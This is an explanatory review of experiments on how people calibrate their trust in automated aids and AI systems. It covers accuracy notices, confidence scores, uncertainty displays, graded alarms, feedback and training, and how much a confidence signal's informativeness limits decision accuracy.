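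In *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues analysed an experiment that gave people cues about when automation might fail. Sixteen people searched aerial images for a target, with an arrow to guide them. Before each search, they chose between an automated assistant, whose arrow appeared at once but was right only 70% of the time, and a human commander, whose arrow was always right but took five seconds to appear. The assistant failed when it had data from only one sensor or when the data was more than 24 hours old. In each of four conditions, participants saw the number of sensors, the age of the data, or both before they chose.

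People mostly chose the assistant when it was going to be right and the commander when it was not. In the researchers' computer model of the task, the search took 3 seconds with a correct arrow from the assistant, 15 with a wrong one, and 8 when the person waited for the commander. On those figures, always choosing the commander takes 8 seconds on average, always choosing the assistant takes 6.6, and choosing by the cues takes 4.5.

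Participants learned what the cues meant by watching the assistant succeed and fail. The computer model learned in the same way, storing each search with its cues and predicting new results from similar past cases. It reproduced most of the human choices without a separate mechanism for trust. Outcome feedback therefore helped a great deal, but only because people could connect each outcome to cues they would recognise the next time.

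The experiment measured participants' choices but did not measure their trust in each case. Participants estimated the assistant's reliability only at the end of each condition, and on average their estimates were too high. A researcher with only those estimates would have found moderate overtrust and missed that participants knew fairly well when to use the assistant.

Evidence about drivers is harder to interpret. In one drive, Ebinger and colleagues combined heavy rain and poor visibility with four slight swerves towards the lane marking, and told participants that half their pay depended on how well they drove. Average trust was 3.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 on a sunny drive without swerves. Drivers also took over more often (3.3 vs. 1.3 times) and spent less time looking at the video (27% vs. 42%).

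These drivers responded to the situation as a whole, but the result doesn't show that they anticipated anything. The rain was a cue, the swerves were evidence of poor performance, and the threat to their pay raised the stakes without changing what the car could do. The researchers also took the ratings 10 and 90 seconds after events such as the swerves. To isolate anticipation, they would have needed a rating after the rain began but before the first swerve.

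*Information vs situation*, a paper about self-driving cars, describes another simulator experiment in which participants rated their trust while driving. Missed alarms affected their trust significantly, but the weather did not. Perhaps drivers respond more readily to failures than to conditions that make failures likely. But if the simulated car drove just as well in the rain, the drivers were right to ignore the weather.

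A good test of whether people anticipate changes in a system's capability needs to measure that capability in every situation tested, and to include situations that look dangerous but don't affect the system. For example, lane keeping may work perfectly on a freshly painted road beside a cliff and fail on a quiet street covered in snow. A driver who expects more failures in both places is responding to danger in general, while one who expects them only in the snow understands what the function depends on. Asking drivers how many bends in 100 the function will handle also makes their answers less likely to reflect fear of the cliff.

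Such a test can reveal gaps that months of feedback from summer driving would leave hidden until the first failure in snow. But drivers need cues to anticipate a change, and some changes give no sign. If a software update makes lane keeping worse on wet roads, the road looks the same, and a driver who has not heard about the update can learn of the change only from the failures that follow.

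## Displays, feedback and training: which dimension each one changes

A driver who hears that a software update has made lane keeping worse on wet roads can lower their trust before the first failure. A notice that the function now handles 82% of bends instead of 85% would help less. It may be just as true, but the driver would trust lane keeping slightly less on every road, wet or dry. What an intervention can change depends largely on how the information it provides varies:

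| Intervention | Example | Dimension it can change |
|---|---|---|
| One accuracy figure for the whole system | "Right on 75% of images" | Calibration of average trust |
| A figure for each function or task | "95% for guns, 55% for explosives" | Functional specificity |
| A signal that follows conditions | A confidence reading that changes during a flight | Temporal specificity |
| A signal for each output | "60% sure about this image" | Discrimination |
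| Feedback on outcomes | "The last answer was wrong" | Any of these, if people can connect outcomes to something they will recognise next time |

An intervention that can change a dimension of trust may fail to do so. Researchers often measure one dimension and assume that another has improved.

### Accuracy figures and warnings about limits

Suppose an officer trusts the X-ray aid at 95 on both tasks, although it is right on 95% of images when checking for guns and 55% when checking for explosives. A notice that the aid is right on 75% of images could bring the officer's mean trust gap from +20 to zero. The officer would then trust the aid at 75 on both tasks, as Emma did.

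The notice could even harm an officer who already trusts the aid at 95 for guns and 55 for explosives. If this officer moved each estimate halfway towards the announced figure of 75, they would trust the aid at 85 and 65. Their mean gap would still be zero, but the difference between their estimates for the two tasks would fall from 40 points to 20. A notice that gave a separate figure for each task would serve both officers better. Giving components separate voices is a less direct way to pursue functional specificity, and the evidence for it is ambiguous.

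A warning about a system's limits can contain more than an accuracy figure. In the skin-lesion experiment, each of the 418 participants received one of five introductions to the program. The first had no example predictions, the second showed confident predictions, the third showed unconfident ones, and the fourth showed one of each. The fifth also showed one of each, and added that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the program's output.

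*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* measured the trust gap by comparing people's ratings with six benchmarks, such as the program's accuracy on the cases each person had seen. People who learned about the program's sensitivity to small distortions trusted its predictions more than people who saw no examples (73 compared with 67 out of 100), but the two groups' gaps differed significantly on only three of the six benchmarks. Showing confident rather than unconfident examples made no significant difference. The cases people saw explained more of the variation than the introductions did.

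Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either, but participants did not see the correct diagnoses, so they could learn little from experience. The published analysis does not compare trust in correct classifications with trust in incorrect ones. A warning about limits might help people spot doubtful outputs, but this experiment provides no evidence that it does.

### Learning what an AI's confidence means

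A confidence score can help people separate right outputs from wrong ones if they know how to read it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn this from experience. Each of 200 participants completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, and an AI said which colour had the most dots and gave its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether their judgement was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help participants judge the AI's answer.

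The AI's overall accuracy was 50% for everyone, but participants saw one of four relations between confidence and correctness:

| Signal | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
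| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People improved with all four signals. With the standard signal, they at first accepted 72% of the AI's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. By the end, they accepted 90% and 18%. With the reversed signal, they at first accepted right answers less often (51%) than wrong ones (68%), but by the end they accepted 73% of the right answers and 35% of the wrong ones.

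Li and Steyvers use an equation in log-odds to describe how a person reads the score. Log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance something is true and the chance it is false. It is zero at 50%, positive above that and negative below.

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here v is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, and c is the AI's stated confidence. The intercept b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers the estimate for every answer. The slope w is sensitivity to stated confidence. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69, so a typical participant would have read a stated confidence of 10% as 29%, 50% as 65%, and 90% as 89%.

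In the model, people adjust their baseline trust and sensitivity after each trial, by an amount that depends on how far their estimate was from the outcome. With the overconfident signal, baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and sensitivity rose to about 2.8. A typical participant then took a stated confidence of 50% to mean a 13% chance of being right, and 90% to mean a 99% chance. With the underconfident signal, baseline trust rose from 0.57 to 2.5.

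The intercept, b, and the slope, w, correspond roughly to calibration and resolution. Changing b alone moves every estimate in the same direction and leaves their order unchanged. A larger w spreads the estimates further apart, and a negative w reverses their order. A statement of overall accuracy can change only b. A participant who knew only that this AI was right half the time would have judged half its answers correctly.

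Li and Steyvers classed 44% of people who saw the reversed signal as non-learners, compared with less than 15% in the other conditions. A non-learner was anyone who judged 12 or fewer of the last 20 answers correctly. This cut-off is rough, because someone who guessed every time would have about a 13% chance of counting as a learner. The non-learners' slope with the reversed signal ended near zero, so they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not begun to treat it as a bad one.

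This experiment measured discrimination directly, by how well people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. It measured calibration by comparing how often people accepted answers at each level of confidence with how often those answers were right. Both improved, although people were judging the AI's answers, not rating their trust in it. Because the session took about nine minutes, any claim that the learning would last or carry over to another system is an assumption.

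The signal was also unusually informative. Someone who read it perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, which corresponds to an AUC above 0.99. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews research on factual questions in which the AUC of language models' confidence was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. With an AUC of 0.79, a perfect reader would judge only about 72% of the answers correctly if half of them were right.

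An AI that is right half the time also gives people about 25 errors to learn from in 50 trials, while one that is right 90% of the time would give them about five.

Even the standard signal was not calibrated in the usual sense. The distributions that Li and Steyvers used imply that answers with a stated confidence of 60% were right about 96% of the time, and that the ideal slope was 8. People's slopes reached only 2.7 to 2.9 with the three signals that were not reversed. Their resolution may still have been too low, but Li and Steyvers estimated the slopes from yes-or-no judgements, so inconsistent answers would also have flattened them.

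### Confidence labels on single answers

People tend to take a confidence label at face value when they haven't had time to learn what it means. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose one of five answers, saw advice from a simulated AI with a high, medium or low confidence label, and could then change their answer.

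The advice was correct for 10 of the puzzles. On eight puzzles the confidence label fitted the advice, which means it was "high" for correct advice or "low" for wrong advice. On seven the label was misleading because these pairings were reversed, and on the remaining five it was "medium". Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with fitting labels and by 2 points on puzzles with misleading ones. Participants often rejected correct advice labelled "low" and were more likely to accept wrong advice when it was labelled "high".

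Fregosi and colleagues call a confidence label "calibrated" when it fits the AI's answer and "miscalibrated" when it misleads. But calibration is a property of many outputs together, and every participant saw the same AI. Its labels were high for a right answer or low for a wrong one in only 8 of 15 cases. Such labels are almost worthless, and participants could not know in advance which ones to believe. The experiment shows how strongly people follow confidence labels, and how much this helps them when a label is right and harms them when it is wrong, but it does not compare a calibrated AI with a miscalibrated one.

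That comparison requires signals that are equally informative and differ only in level, like the standard, overconfident and underconfident signals in *Learning to Trust*. People ended up almost equally accurate with all three, so feedback had removed most of the inaccuracy caused by miscalibration.

Fregosi and colleagues also gave everyone the puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles may have contributed to the result. They measured accuracy, reliance and how useful people found the advice, but they did not measure trust and only assumed it had become better matched to the AI.

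A single label may also be too coarse for a chatbot's answer, which can combine a well-known fact with a doubtful one. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang tested more detailed displays in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026). They asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and showed them a language model's answers, half of which were right. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either one score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or shading that marked uncertain words.

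| Display | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 | 64.6% |
| Shading of words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 | 64.8% |

Villavicencio and colleagues found that shading raised overall agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, but it did so for right and wrong answers alike. No display significantly changed people's final accuracy, or the difference between their agreement with right answers and with wrong ones. That difference is a behavioural measure of the dimension that a signal for each output is supposed to improve. People's ratings of their confidence in the model's answers also did not separate right from wrong answers significantly better with any display.

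The scores for each step also reduced checking. People clicked on a link in 32% of cases, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty information, and they searched the web less often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the display as a substitute for outside sources. This would be reasonable if the scores were good, but the researchers deliberately did not correct the model's scores for overconfidence. They also calculated uncertainty differently for each display, so the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of signal quality.

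### Graded alarms

A graded alarm adds a rough confidence signal to a yes-or-no warning. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had 18 graduate students search luggage images for weapons at a simulated subway checkpoint. They used an automated aid that was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of images, with six students at each level, and they knew how accurate it was. The yes-or-no alarm showed either "danger" or "safe", and the graded alarm added "warning" and "possible safe" for less certain cases.

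With the 90% reliable aid, students were significantly worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones when they used the graded alarm. On average, they did worse than the aid would have done alone. Zhou recommends graded alarms for less reliable aids, arguing that they carry more information and draw more of the operator's attention. But the two alarms did not differ significantly at 70% or 80% reliability, so the experiment does not show that grading helped at those levels.

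The frequencies of the messages show why grading has less to offer as an aid improves. At every level of reliability, most "warning" messages were false. Someone who looked only at the messages and wanted to make as few errors as possible would treat "warning" as safe. Compared with following the two-message alarm, this would add five correct decisions per 100 images at 70% reliability, two at 80% and one at 90%. (A real screener would check those bags, because missing a weapon is worse than searching a bag for nothing.)

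However, a small benefit is not a harm, and students could have ignored the grades. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused stress and confusion. This is plausible, but there were only six students at each level, so someone should repeat the experiment before designers act on it.

Zhou measured how well students detected weapons, which depends on their own eyesight and skill as well as on how they used the aid. Students rated their trust once for each type of alarm, so the ratings can't show whether they trusted the graded alarm's "danger" signal more than its "warning" signal, which is the discrimination that a graded alarm ought to improve.

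### Updated confidence and training

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, argued that operators who know only a system's overall reliability find it hard to decide when to follow its advice. They had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence.

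The pilots with updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The better estimates are evidence of improved calibration, although they measure a belief about the aid rather than trust itself. An updated display seems best suited to improving temporal specificity, but the fewer stalls are only indirect evidence of that improvement. Pilots might have avoided stalls because their trust fell along with the aid's confidence, or because the display made them more alert in general.

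In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada focus on detecting poor calibration when it arises and then correcting it, rather than on continuous displays. With this approach, people might not have to watch a display all the time. But a detector based on behaviour measures reliance, which is only an indirect sign of trust.

Training can prepare people for changes in an aid's performance before they happen. In 1998, Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman argued that users' main difficulty was not understanding the conditions in which a decision aid performs well or badly. They proposed training people to recognise those conditions and judge when to check the aid's advice. Such training aims to improve resolution and temporal specificity, whereas a course that only urges caution would lower trust in all conditions.

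The feedback experiments fit this proposal. Feedback helped participants in Blaha and colleagues' study, who had cues to the assistant's failures, but not participants in Holland and Neyedli's study, who had no such cues. Neither study tested a training course, so the benefit of teaching people the conditions directly is still mostly an assumption.

### The limit set by the available signals

No display or training can raise discrimination above what the available information allows. If an aid marks two bags as dangerous, each with 70% confidence, and the images look equally suspicious to the officer, the officer has no reason to trust one alarm more than the other, even if only one is right. The highest possible AUC comes from ranking outputs by the chance that each is right, given all that the person can observe and knows. Practice can bring people closer to this ranking, but improving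 the ranking itself takes better signals or more knowledge.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, calculated what this means for decisions. Their simplest model has an ideal user who is right with the same probability h on every case, and an AI with accuracy m. The user follows the AI whenever its answer is more likely to be right than their own:

Final accuracy = h × [m × Φ(r) + (1 − m) × Φ(r + d)] + m × [1 − Φ(r)]

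r = (log-odds of h − log-odds of m) ÷ d − d ÷ 2

In this formula, d measures how informative the AI's confidence is, as the difference between its average confidence in right and wrong answers, in log-odds, divided by the standard deviation. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and r is the point where users switch from their own answer to the AI's. The first part of the formula covers cases where users keep their own answer, and the second covers right answers they accept from the AI.

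Li and Steyvers then had 110 people identify the most common of four colours in an animation, see an AI's answer and confidence, and revise their own answer if they wished. Participants did this 100 times, with feedback. The last column applies the formula to each group's accuracy before advice:

| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
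| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People came within about 4 points of the ideal in every group, and more informative confidence led to better decisions. The AI that was right 55% of the time helped people more than any of the first three, which were right 66% of the time, because people could tell from its confidence when to ignore it.

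In the first group, people did slightly better than the ideal user. Chance could explain the one-point difference, but people can also outperform this ideal because they have some idea of when they are right, while the ideal user in the formula is equally sure of every answer. Li and Steyvers also give a more general formula in which the user's confidence varies.

When a model's confidence only weakly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, avoiding errors means withholding many right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a language model that was wrong 25% of the time and had well-calibrated confidence with an AUC of 0.71. Withholding the least certain answers to reduce the error rate to 5% also removed 52% of the right answers. With an AUC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. Wording that matches the model's confidence, as in the reanalysis by Steyvers and colleagues, can't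 separate right answers from wrong ones any better than the confidence itself does.

A confidence signal also does less to help people judge whether an answer is right when errors are rare. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and its confidence has an AUC of 0.79. Someone who made the best possible use of that confidence to judge each answer right or wrong would be correct about 90.3% of the time, while someone who accepted every answer would be correct 90% of the time. The confidence would still help people choose which answers to check first, especially if an undetected error would have serious consequences.

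Users' own knowledge can raise the limit. Suppose the AI's confidence has an AUC of 0.79, and a user who ignored it could reach 0.70 from their own knowledge of the subject. If the two are independent, combining them optimally gives an AUC of about 0.83, but the user's knowledge adds nothing if they doubt exactly the same answers as the AI.

The remedy for a low AUC depends on what people could see. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues could not see the model's confidence, so their low AUC is poor evidence that they needed training. If they had seen it and still done no better, practice with feedback would have been the more promising remedy.
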